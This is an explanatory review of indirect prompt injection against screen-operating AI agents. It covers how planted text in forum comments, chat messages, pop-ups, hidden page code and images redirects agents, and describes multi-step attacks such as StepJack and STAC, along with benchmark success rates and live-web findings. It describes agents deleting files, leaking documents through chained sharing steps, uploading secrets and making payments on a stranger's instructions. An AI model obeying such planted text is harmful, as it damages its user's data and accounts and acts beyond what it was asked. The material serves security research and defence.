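# Indirect prompt injection against agents that operate screens: adaptive and multi-step attacks, transfer between models, and low-harm injections

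## How a GUI agent works and why planted text can redirect it

A GUI agent is an AI system that reads a screen and operates a browser or desktop for a user. GUI stands for graphical user interface, which means the windows, buttons and menus on the screen. Many papers call these systems "computer-use agents". The user types a request, such as installing a program or filling in a booking form, and the agent clicks, scrolls and types until it has finished. Along the way it reads whatever the screen shows, and much of it was written by strangers in forum comments, shared documents and chat messages. Someone who plants instructions in such content can sometimes get the agent to do things its user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack needs no bug in the browser or operating system because it relies on how the agent normally works.

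### The loop of observation and action

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system, built on a language model, that perceives its environment, keeps state between turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools. A GUI agent's tools are a mouse, a keyboard and, usually, a terminal.

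The model only generates text, and a program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, *Computer use tool*, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more of them, for example a left click at certain pixel coordinates. The harness performs them in order, captures the result (often a screenshot) and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the harness reaches its limit on turns.

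Anthropic's list has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, zooming in, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. Developers typically add a command line and a text editor, so the agent can also change files without opening a window. OpenAI also lets the model write short scripts that operate the interface, an approach its developer guide recommends for GPT-6 Astra. A single script can hold loops and many actions. Claude models can likewise return a batch of actions in one reply. Because one batch may complete a whole procedure, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve consequential steps to check before each action.

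The model receives results in several forms. A screenshot is an image, so the model has to make out the words in it. An agent that works inside web pages may also receive the page's text and its accessibility tree, a structured list of links, fields and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* combines this with screenshots. A terminal command returns plain text. Any of these can contain words an outsider wrote.

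### One context for everybody's words

The model's record of a task is its context, the full sequence of material that the harness supplies at each turn. In Anthropic's sample code, the harness appends every reply and result to a list and sends the whole list again each turn. By the tenth turn, the context therefore holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and everything the agent has seen, including a comment that entered on turn four.

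Anthropic's format returns the results of actions in a message with the role "user", although a label inside the message marks them as tool results. Finished products work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a Chrome extension in which web pages and emails reach the model as tool results. The agent needs these results to do its work, but attackers can put text in them.

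Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers largely solved. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms and got the database to run them. The fix was parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation treats some tokens as commands and others as data. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give priority to the user, or run a detector over incoming text. He thinks each of these lowers the risk, but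 only by adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not inherently make.

Chat models do receive their input in labelled roles: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and tool output. The provider's software inserts the labels, and providers train models to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. When they applied it to 200 real conversations with the users' messages relabelled as tool output, it still gave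 an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, that the messages were user text. The probability for tool output never exceeded 20 percent.

So both the label and the wording affect how the model internally registers text, but the wording has the stronger effect, and whoever wrote the page controls it. The effect also shows in behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make a page-summarising agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the injected command fixed and varied the text around it. The agent uploaded the file in 2 percent of attempts when the command registered least as user text, and in 70 percent when it registered most. The framing might also influence the model in some other way, though the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the role that each framing claimed. They did not probe larger models.

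If David C is right, prompt injection may well never be fixed the way SQL injection was. If the problem instead lies in how current models represent roles, better training or design might in principle fix it, and Ye and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. However, the definition covers only single exchanges, and a GUI agent works through many.

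Anthropic acknowledges to its customers that Claude will, in some circumstances, follow commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the customers' instructions. OpenAI tells developers that text on a screen cannot grant permission or override the user. Developers are meant to enforce this rule in their own software as well as in the model's instructions, which suggests that the model cannot guarantee it.

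### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and might, for instance, talk a chatbot into revealing its confidential instructions. In an indirect injection, an attacker leaves instructions somewhere the system will later read, and the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and name of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that text on the page could steer the assistant even when human visitors could not see it. They argued that processing text from an untrusted source had become comparable to running a stranger's program.

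Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but didn't measure success rates. The systems were also less capable than today's, mostly answering questions, with some ability to call other services. A GUI agent may have access to the user's files and logged-in accounts. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has many privileges and uses them on behalf of someone who has few. David C thinks this is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection is.

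### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a photo tool by following a certain forum thread. On the first turn, the model requests a screenshot and receives a picture of the desktop. It then opens the browser, goes to the thread and takes another screenshot. The context now contains the thread's original question, an answer with the correct installation command, and a later comment from a stranger saying that the installation also needs an empty file in the Documents folder. The user did not ask for this file, and the tool does not need it.

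The model generates its next action from all of this together. It may request only the installation command, or it may first request a command that creates the file, then install the tool and report that everything is ready. The harness carries out either sequence because both use ordinary commands that the agent is allowed to run. If the model creates the file, the user still has a working photo tool and no reason to look in Documents.

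An empty file is harmless, but *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the same situation in which the supposed setup step deletes a sensitive file, weakens a permission or uploads a password.

The agent can't protect itself here by ignoring every instruction it finds on a web page, because the user sent it to the thread for instructions. The installation command was also written by a stranger, and the agent has to follow it to do its job. The agent needs to distinguish the steps that serve the request from a step that does not, and for unfamiliar software this takes knowledge that both the agent and the user may lack.

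### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most studies in this field assume a weak attacker. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a test framework that joins a virtual desktop to copies of real websites, lets the attacker place text only where a site allows people to write, such as in a comment or a shared file. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the agent's standing instructions or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The attacker also does not know what the user will ask and has to guess from the page. For example, people who visit a thread about installing a program probably want to install it. The study tests cases in which the guess is right, so its figures describe what happens when the planted text suits the user's request, but not how often it does.

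Xiong and colleagues assume the same limits but let the attacker rehearse. The attacker plants the text before the run and does not intervene afterwards, but can first test attacks on an accessible agent and see the screens, the actions, any reasoning that the model returns to the application, and whether each attempt worked. The attacker has no access to the weights or the hidden reasoning. This is more feedback than an outsider would get from a stranger's agent, but an attacker could collect much of it from a private copy of a similar agent and then try the resulting attack on other agents.

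### What counts as a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that worked, but studies differ in what they count as an attack and what they count as success. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful runs divided by all runs. The per-case rate is the share of cases in which at least one of several runs succeeded, where a case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. If every case has the same number of runs, the per-case rate is always at least as high as the per-attempt rate. Repeated attempts and sampling error both affect how informative the per-case rate is. Liao and colleagues run each case three times and count it as a success if any run succeeds.

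An attack can be counted as successful when the agent begins the attacker's action, or only when it completes it. Liao and colleagues check for completion with scripts that inspect the machine afterwards, for example to see whether a file is gone. To identify attempts, they have another language model read the record of the run, which is weaker evidence. In their 864 cases, with the agent starting at the planted content, GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5 percent and completed it in 66.2 percent. Many of the failures came from the agent's clumsiness, especially when the goal was to steal data, which takes several steps.

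User-task completion is the share of runs in which the agent did what its user asked. Joint success is stricter than plain ASR because it requires both the attacker's goal and the user's task to be complete at the end of the same run. Xiong and colleagues use it as their main measure. It captures the attacks a user is least likely to notice, but a run in which the agent wrecks the machine and never installs the program the user asked for counts as zero. They acknowledge that the measure does not cover every form of harmful interference.

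The measured attack rate also depends on where the test starts. An end-to-end evaluation starts where a real user would, so an agent that gets lost on the way never meets the injection and looks safe. A decoupled evaluation places the agent directly at the planted content. Liao and colleagues tried both on 50 cases, chosen because attacks on them succeeded most often. The completed-attack rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was 100 percent in the decoupled evaluation and 50 percent in the end-to-end one.

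Researchers must also decide how to treat human confirmation, when an agent pauses to ask its user to approve an action. Liao and colleagues count the attack as a failure if the agent pauses during the attacker's action, because they assume the user would refuse. They also test a version of the agent whose user approves everything.

The invented results below show how much these choices can differ. An agent attempts each of five cases twice, end to end, in the photo-tool setting.

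| Run | Case | Reached the comment | Began the extra action | Completed it | Finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | B | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | C | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | C | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | D | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 | D | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | E | no | no | no | no |
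| 10 | E | yes | no | no | yes |

The same ten runs give all of these rates:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint success, per attempt | 2 of 10 runs | 20% |
| ASR, per attempt | 3 of 10 runs | 30% |
| ASR among runs that reached the comment | 3 of 8 runs | 37.5% |
| Joint success, per case | 2 of 5 cases | 40% |
| Attempted attacks, per attempt | 5 of 10 runs | 50% |
| ASR, per case | 3 of 5 cases | 60% |
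| User-task completion | 6 of 10 runs | 60% |

The 30 percent figure is the likelihood that a single errand ends in damage. The 60 percent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can count on two visits from similar agents. The 37.5 percent figure comes closest to a decoupled result but isn't one, because a decoupled test would also have shown the agent the comment in runs 3 and 9, where the attack might have succeeded or failed.

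## Where planted content enters, in tests and on real sites

An attacker who wants to redirect a GUI agent first needs an injection surface, the researchers' term for a place that outsiders can write to and agents will read. Forum comments, shared documents and banner adverts are all injection surfaces, but different people control them, and they look different to the agent and to its user. An attacker may try several and keep the one that works.

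### Posts and comments

Almost anyone can post a forum comment or a product review. An agent that works from screenshots sees a planted comment much as a person does, in the same typeface and layout as the comments around it. A person who knew the software being discussed might find the planted advice odd, but users often send an agent to a thread because they don't want to read it themselves.

Liao and colleagues built RedTeamCUA because earlier test beds could not safely show what such a comment might do to a computer. Some offered a realistic desktop, but its browser could reach the live web, where a hijacked agent might harm real people. Others offered safe copies of websites but no desktop. RedTeamCUA combines copied websites with a desktop, an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine that the researchers can restore to a saved state after each run. The desktop's browser opens copies of a forum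 similar to Reddit, the file-sharing service ownCloud and the workplace chat service Rocket.Chat. Before each run, a script writes the attacker's text into the site's database, so every agent sees the same words in the same place.

The 864 cases pair nine ordinary errands, such as installing a program or setting up a coding project, with 24 attacker goals. Each of the 216 resulting scenarios has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the planted instruction can be in plain language or code. In some cases the attack runs from the web to the desktop, as when a comment leads the agent to delete a system file or stop a service. In others it returns to the web, and the agent posts or sends a private file where the attacker can read it. Liao and colleagues wrote all the planted text to one pattern, emphasizing that the text is important and presenting the extra action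 as a requirement of the user's task. They use scripts to confirm completed attacks because the planted text might mislead a language model judge as well as the agent.

The original results, from 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. In the decoupled evaluation, the per-case attack success rate was 42.9 percent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools and 7.6 percent against Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time. Operator's rate was low in large part because it often stopped to ask the user. When the user approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9 percent. Every agent, like GPT-4o, attempted the attacker's goal more often than it achieved it. Attacks worked less well when the user's request was detailed.

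In the March 2026 version of the study, Liao and colleagues also ran newer Claude models end to end on the same 50 high-success cases as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and inspected the outcomes by hand. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the attacker's goal in 38 of the 46 cases counted (83 percent), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25 of 50. Because the cases were selected for high attack success, these rates are probably higher than the full set would give, and they do not show that agents got worse after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks succeeded end to end at the same rate against Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but failed for different reasons. In 15 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the planted text. Opus 4.6 always found it, and in the 25 cases where the attack failed, it identified the injection in its reasoning and continued the user's task. Opus 4.5 did this in only three cases.

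### Shared files and messages

Fewer people can write in a company's shared folder or chat than on a public forum, though anyone with an email address can send the company mail. The agent reads the message or document as one more screen of content. A person would also see the sender's name and might know whether that sender usually gives such instructions.

In RedTeamCUA, agents succeeded in stealing data only through the chat service, Rocket.Chat, and not through the forum or ownCloud. The success rate in chat ranged from 3.3 percent for Operator to 33.3 percent for the base version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust direct messages more than public comments, and that sending a file seems natural in a chat window. Theft through chat also takes fewer steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents also attempted it more often. With Anthropic's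 computer-use tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 82 percent of the chat thefts, 53 percent of those on the forum and 50 percent of those in ownCloud. Operator attempted fewer in chat than in ownCloud, but only with its safety checks on.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also tests messages, along with pop-ups. "VPI" stands for visual prompt injection, meaning planted instructions that are plainly visible on the screen. Its 306 cases use imitations of five services. The planted text appears in messages on Messenger and in an email inbox, and in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. More than half the cases involve both stealing private data and making an unauthorised change, such as altering a file.

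The researchers tested agents that could control the whole computer and agents that could use only a browser. About 219 cases required the whole computer and the other 87 or so only a browser, so the two groups faced different cases. Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had completed the attacker's task. Their verdicts matched human labels 95 percent of the time. The table gives completed attacks as a percentage of cases, averaged over three runs.

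| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The Messenger column covers only 23 cases across both groups, so its differences are less certain than the others. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted nearly all the pop-ups but fell for about half the messages. It often recognised the pop-ups as attacks, including in 64 percent of the Booking cases, whereas each Claude model recognised fewer than 16 percent of the email attacks. The planted message's position in the inbox mattered less, and attacks often succeeded whether it came first or last.

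The risk from planted content can depend heavily on what the user asks the agent to do. Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kind of inbox with two different requests. It attempted the planted task 96.7 percent of the time when asked to reply to emails, but 16.7 percent of the time when asked to summarise them. The researchers think the attacker's request fits in with replying because replying already involves composing and sending messages.

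### Adverts and pop-ups

Advertisers, site owners and sellers with their own shop pages can all show visitors promotional boxes. A person and an agent both see a box with words and a button. The person has probably closed thousands of them and does it by habit, but an agent has that habit only if it learned it in training.

Tests of pop-ups began with a 2024 study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, who placed them over desktop screens and web pages and counted how often agents clicked. The study showed that agents could be distracted, but not what they would do next. Cao and colleagues also object that the attack needed inside knowledge to work well. Their own pop-ups contain a full request, such as finding a file of bank details and using it to complete a form, and they score each run through to the end. In the later version of their study, GPT-5 completed 84 to 97 percent of the pop-up attacks, depending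 on the site.

The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ sharply. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole-computer agents' lower rates to defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system and that the browser framework lacks. This may be part of the reason, but the two versions faced different cases, and the browser version did better on Messenger. The researchers also suggest that Claude resisted the BBC pop-ups because such boxes are uncommon on that site and have little to do with summarising the news. But GPT-5 followed nearly all the BBC pop-ups it faced, so an unusual setting does not protect every agent.

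Liao and colleagues left these pop-ups out of RedTeamCUA because websites have design rules and access controls that stop strangers from adding boxes to a page. Cao and colleagues reply that an attacker can legitimately control some content, such as a shop page on Amazon. That answers the objection for marketplaces, but a pop-up on a news site would still have to come through the site's own code or its advertising system. The high rates are for agents that have already met a pop-up, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to meet one. Cao and colleagues admit that a person watching would easily notice the pop-up, but their test assumes that nobody is watching.

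### Text hidden in the page's code

A web page's code may include text that visitors never see, such as notes between programmers, descriptions meant for search engines, and text that a style rule makes transparent or moves off the screen. The site's owner can write all of this, as can anyone who breaks into the site, but people who can only leave comments usually cannot.

Hidden text on a page may reach an agent if its harness passes along the page's underlying text, but not if the harness sends only screenshots. For this reason, Cao and colleagues chose words that were both visible on the screen and present in the code. Attackers sometimes plant text in the labels that websites supply for screen readers, and an agent may receive those labels in the accessibility tree. The form of the input also matters for visible text. When Liao and colleagues gave agents the accessibility tree, attacks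 through visible comments could become less successful, but the agents could also become worse at the user's task.

Planted instructions on real sites are often hidden, but many are not. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classifies planted instructions that the company's systems detected on the web. Plain visible text accounted for 37.8 percent of the delivery methods. Just under a fifth put the words in the attributes of page elements, where browsers do not normally display them, and 16.9 percent used style rules that stop the browser from showing the text. Even visible text can be easy to miss, as in one example where the instruction sits in the footer, among fine print that visitors seldom read.

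### Words that exist only in the picture

Anyone who can upload a product photo can include a caption in it that appears nowhere in the page's text. A filter that checks only that text will miss the caption, but a model that works from screenshots can read it, as can a person who looks at the photo. Attackers can also manipulate the agent in ways that are much harder for people to see. Cao and colleagues describe WebInject, a system that calculates pixel changes to steer the agent towards a particular action and applies them as the page loads.

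On phones the distinction largely disappears, because many agents work mainly from the rendered screen and receive even an ordinary comment as part of an image. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of attacks for this setting, built from 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. One model located the areas that users fill in, such as reviews and profiles. Another wrote a harmless user goal for the screen, then text that might draw an agent away from it. The software rejected text that read like an open command. An image editor then rendered the rest in the app's own style, either as ordinary text or as a caption inside a photo.

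The process produced 1,111 altered screenshots. The researchers showed each one, with its user goal, to five models and asked for a single action. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action instead of the one the user's goal called for.

Attack success rates ranged from 23.0 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. They varied more between apps, averaging 20 percent on TikTok and 43 percent on Amazon across the five models. Guo and colleagues think this reflects how much of the screen shows content from users. That is plausible, but ten apps with at most ten screenshots each are thin evidence. The attacker's aim mattered even more. Attacks often got models to wait or follow a link, with success rates as high as 88 percent in this group of aims, but seldom got them to press the back button.

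Some of the successes counted in these rates may be ordinary mistakes, because Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the models chose the correct action on the same screens without an attack. They tried to limit this problem but say they did not eliminate it. They also tested only one action at a time, so the results don't show whether the agent would have corrected itself on the next screen. The models were general-purpose ones given a set of phone actions, not models built to operate phones.

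A person might not have spotted the forgeries. Three raters gave them an average of 3.02 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.52 for an earlier set of attacks called AgentHazard, but the raters agreed only weakly, so the absolute scores mean little. In the 200 samples that a language model scored for realism, crude forgeries worked about as well as convincing ones. A filter that looks for bad rendering would therefore not single out the most dangerous attacks. One such filter performed poorly in the researchers' test, flagging 59 percent of the altered screenshots but also 35 of the 96 genuine ones.

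### What researchers have found on live sites

All the tests so far used altered images or copies of sites. Several security teams have also searched the real web, where they can see the planted text but usually not the agents that read it.

Google ran the broadest search and described it on its security blog. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month but leaves out most social media. They looked for familiar prompt-injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage belonged on its page, and checked the remaining candidates by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

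Many of the genuine attempts were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted summaries to include extra context, others wanted assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete the user's files. They thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. The number of malicious attempts they found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many.

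Unit 42 found a different mix of aims. The most common was to request irrelevant output, which does little damage, at 28.6 percent, followed by destroying data at 14.2 percent and getting past automated content moderation at 9.5 percent. These are shares of what one company's systems detected, and Unit 42 does not say how many pages that was.

The best-documented attempt in Unit 42's report targeted an automated advert checker. In December 2025, the researchers found a page selling "military glasses" at a false discount, with fake customer comments. The page contained 24 planted passages, most of them hidden, meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a checker in real use.

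*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, examines ten live examples. Two promote a person or a website. Three only disrupt or silence the assistant's output, one of them by requesting a poem about corn. The other five have plainly harmful aims, including stealing a secret key, deleting files and making a $5,000 payment through PayPal. At least one of the sites is also on Unit 42's list, so the two totals cannot simply be added together.

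Google and Sewani disagree about who plants this content. Google's researchers mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing jokes. Sewani noticed similar wording on several sites and concluded that organised groups were sharing tools. Similar wording is weak evidence of shared tools, since people also copy each other's jokes and examples. Google's much wider search found little sign of sophisticated attacks, though it might have missed those that avoid familiar phrases.

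The clearest evidence of deliberate commercial use is for promotion. Microsoft (2026) described companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's AI assistant with a prefilled request that also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source or to recommend it first. The instruction arrives through the link, not the content of a page, and is meant to influence later conversations as well. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count doesn't measure how many recommendations changed.

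These reports don't provide enough data to calculate the overall share of low-harm attempts. All of Microsoft's finds were promotional, and half of Sewani's ten cases were promotion or nuisance. Unit 42 rated the severity of its twelve cases by the attacker's intention rather than the result, and classed two as low, two as medium and eight as high or critical. Sewani and Unit 42 chose their cases to illustrate the threat, which probably favours dramatic ones. Google's impression that most finds were pranks, promotion or similar is likely closer to what an agent would meet on an ordinary page, but Google gives no numbers.

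There is much less evidence of harm than of planted text. Sewani writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but he shows only the text on the pages. Neither he nor Google nor Unit 42 identifies a victim. A search of web pages is unlikely to show whether anyone was harmed, because the evidence would be in an agent's logs or someone's payment records.

The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on traps it had found on the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One was a fake software documentation page that instructed AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler had its agent visit the page in a sandbox, using 26 different language models in turn, and four of them made the payment. A second trap was a site posing as DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5,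 judged it legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. The tests show that text already on the web can redirect some models, but not that anyone outside Zscaler's sandbox lost money through an agent.

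## Attacks divided into steps that look harmless one at a time

Most planted instructions in tests state the attacker's goal outright, and newer models often recognise them. An attacker can instead use what researchers call a multi-step injection, which splits the goal into several smaller requests that each look harmless. This gets around safety checks that judge one action at a time, but it also gives the agent more chances to get sidetracked or stop before the attacker gains anything.

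### Why a check on single actions misses the harm

Suppose an agent that is setting up a program copies a private document into a folder in the user's online storage, changes the folder's settings so that anyone with the link can open it, and pastes the link into a public forum reply. People do each of these things every day for good reasons, but together they make the document public.

| Action | What a check on this action alone has to go on | Situation afterwards |
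|---|---|---|
| Copy a document into a folder | Both locations belong to the user | The document sits in a private folder |
| Let anyone with the link open the folder | A common sharing setting, with no list of the folder's contents | The document is open to anyone who has the link, but no outsider has it |
| Post the link in a public reply | A line of text with an ordinary link in it | Strangers can read the document |

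A check that receives only the current action can't detect this attack, because posting the link is harmful only because of what the folder contains and who can open it, and earlier actions determined both. A stricter check, such as one that blocks every change to sharing settings, would stop the attack but would also stop users who simply want to share a folder. Any single-action check has this trade-off when each step of the attack is also common in honest work.

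If the check also received the folder's contents and settings, it could flag the third action as exposing a private document. If it also received the user's request, it could flag the copying and sharing as irrelevant to setting up a program.

*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a study of comments planted in software installation threads, argues that auditing action by action cannot separate benign from malicious behaviour. A hijacked agent browses, clicks, installs packages and replies to posts, as it would in normal work. The argument is convincing for attacks made up entirely of such actions. But many attackers want something that looks suspicious by itself, such as deleting a system file or uploading a password, and a single-action check might still stop that step.

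The agent usually has more information than the check, because its context contains the user's request and every earlier action. Some tests remove that context. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compares whole harmful tasks with the same tasks split into harmless parts, and clears the conversation history between parts, so the agent never sees the full plan. A GUI agent following planted instructions normally keeps its history, so if it completes the attack, it had the earlier steps available and failed to connect them.

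### The same method against agents that call tools

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents that call software functions instead of operating a screen. In its example, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to free up space by deleting all ZIP files. The last step destroys the only remaining copy.

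Li and colleagues automated building such chains. One language model plans two to six calls, of which only the last may be harmful. Another runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that fail, and a third writes a plausible request for each early call. The agent under test then receives an invented conversation in which it appears to have already made the early calls, and the attacker has up to three turns to obtain the final one. Across 483 cases and eight agents, including GPT-4.1, the average success rate was 91.2 percent, and it exceeded 90 percent for all but one agent.

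The 91.2 percent figure measures how often an agent takes the harmful last step when its user seems to be asking and the invented history shows it agreeing to every earlier step. Because that history is invented, the agent has no chance to stop partway through. The attacker in STAC speaks as the user, perhaps through a stolen account, and knows which tools and data the agent has. Li and colleagues report that attackers without this knowledge did substantially worse, and they leave indirect injection to future work. The figure is therefore little evidence of how well an attack planted in web content would work.

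STAC also succeeded more often than MT-AgentRisk, another method of splitting harmful tasks, at 95.1 versus 53.2 percent of 390 shared cases. Steps in MT-AgentRisk can look harmful by themselves, and the method does not test them in the environment first. Li and colleagues attribute STAC's higher success rate to both differences, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### StepJack and two independent tests of it

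StepJack, which Zhan, Rafiey and colleagues published in August 2026, applies the method to GUI agents and planted content. Xiong and colleagues, who compared their own attack with it, describe how it works. A language model proposes several ways to divide the attacker's goal into steps. Other models score each proposal on whether the steps together still achieve the goal and whether each step looks safe, and the first model uses the scores to revise its proposals. A separate agent then tries the best candidates to confirm that they are feasible. The attacker spreads the chosen steps over linked forum posts, so the target agent meets them one at a time as it follows the links.

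StepJack uses a single-step safety check to build the attack, so a defender who relies on a similar check will face steps that have already passed one. In the feasibility trial, the agent receives the steps as instructions from its user. The trial therefore shows that an agent can carry out the steps, but not that another agent will accept them from a stranger's post. StepJack gets no feedback from the target, so the sequence stays the same however the target responds.

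Xiong and colleagues ran StepJack on 50 forum cases chosen at random from RedTeamCUA, with ten rounds of refinement per case. They counted joint success and used scripts to inspect the machine afterwards.

Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conartist*, also ran StepJack to compare it with their own attack. They used 576 cases in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that worked through tool calls rather than a graphical interface in these tests. They allowed up to three attempts per case and counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent completed the user's task. They confirmed success from logs and from snapshots of the environment before and after each run.

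| Test of StepJack | Agent's model | Cases | Success requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | Attacker's goal and user's task | 10% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | Attacker's goal and user's task | 12% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | Attacker's goal and user's task | 14% |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Plus | 576 | Attacker's goal | 8.51% |
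| Rong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 576 | Attacker's goal | 6.77% |
| Rong and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 576 | Attacker's goal | 3.47% |
| Rong and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 576 | Attacker's goal | 1.74% |

The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Rong and colleagues' definition of success is easier to meet, yet their rates are lower, which could be due to the models, the tasks or the switch from screens to tools. They also adapted existing attacks that did not fit the new setting, which may have weakened StepJack. Both teams were testing StepJack as a rival to their own methods, so neither had much incentive to make it work as well as possible.

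Xiong and colleagues also tried RedTeamCUA's standard planted comment, which states the attacker's goal openly and urgently, on the same 50 cases. Against Opus 4.6, the standard comment succeeded in eight cases and StepJack in five. The counts were two and six against Opus 4.8, and zero and seven against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Splitting the goal therefore seems to help mainly against models that have learned to reject an openly stated one.

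Xiong and colleagues observe that StepJack was the only existing method they tested whose success did not decline with stronger models. The evidence for this is weak, because the results differ by only one case from each model to the next, and three models from two companies do not form a clear order of strength. The Gemini result is more informative, because whatever stopped the blunt comment in all 50 cases did not stop every divided attack.

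### Why fixed sequences usually fail

Rong and colleagues found that about 29 to 35 percent of attacks, depending on the model, never got past planning because StepJack could not produce a usable sequence. Against GPT-5.4, 401 of the 576 attacks reached the agent. Of these, 298 failed to induce the intended harmful action and 20 counted as successes. In the other 83, the agent presumably did part of what the attacker wanted without achieving the goal.

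Of the 20 successes, 11 came from travel tasks and seven from database tasks. StepJack never succeeded in seven of the 11 scenarios, including email, web browsing and the file system. A simpler comparison attack, which used a multi-step sequence written in advance by people for each scenario, did somewhat better against GPT-5.4, at 5.21 percent. StepJack's automated division of the goal did not make up for its use of a fixed sequence.

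Rong and colleagues attribute these failures to how StepJack connects its steps. Each step prepares for the next, but the steps need not have much to do with what the user asked for. An agent may follow the early steps because they are harmless. When it reaches a step that accesses sensitive data or otherwise attracts scrutiny, nothing in the user's task explains that step, and the agent is likely to stop. Attacks that leave the user's task early therefore rarely succeed.

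An agent can often be distracted by a multi-step attack but seldom compromised. For example, if it follows each of four harmless-looking steps 90 percent of the time, then takes the sensitive fifth action 10 percent of the time, and these chances are independent, the complete attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 of runs, or about 6.6 percent. Yet the agent begins to follow the attack in 90 percent of runs. Dividing the early steps further may make each one look more harmless, but it adds places where the agent can stop or get lost. The sensitive action is also hard to split into harmless steps, because at some point the agent has to delete the file or send the password.

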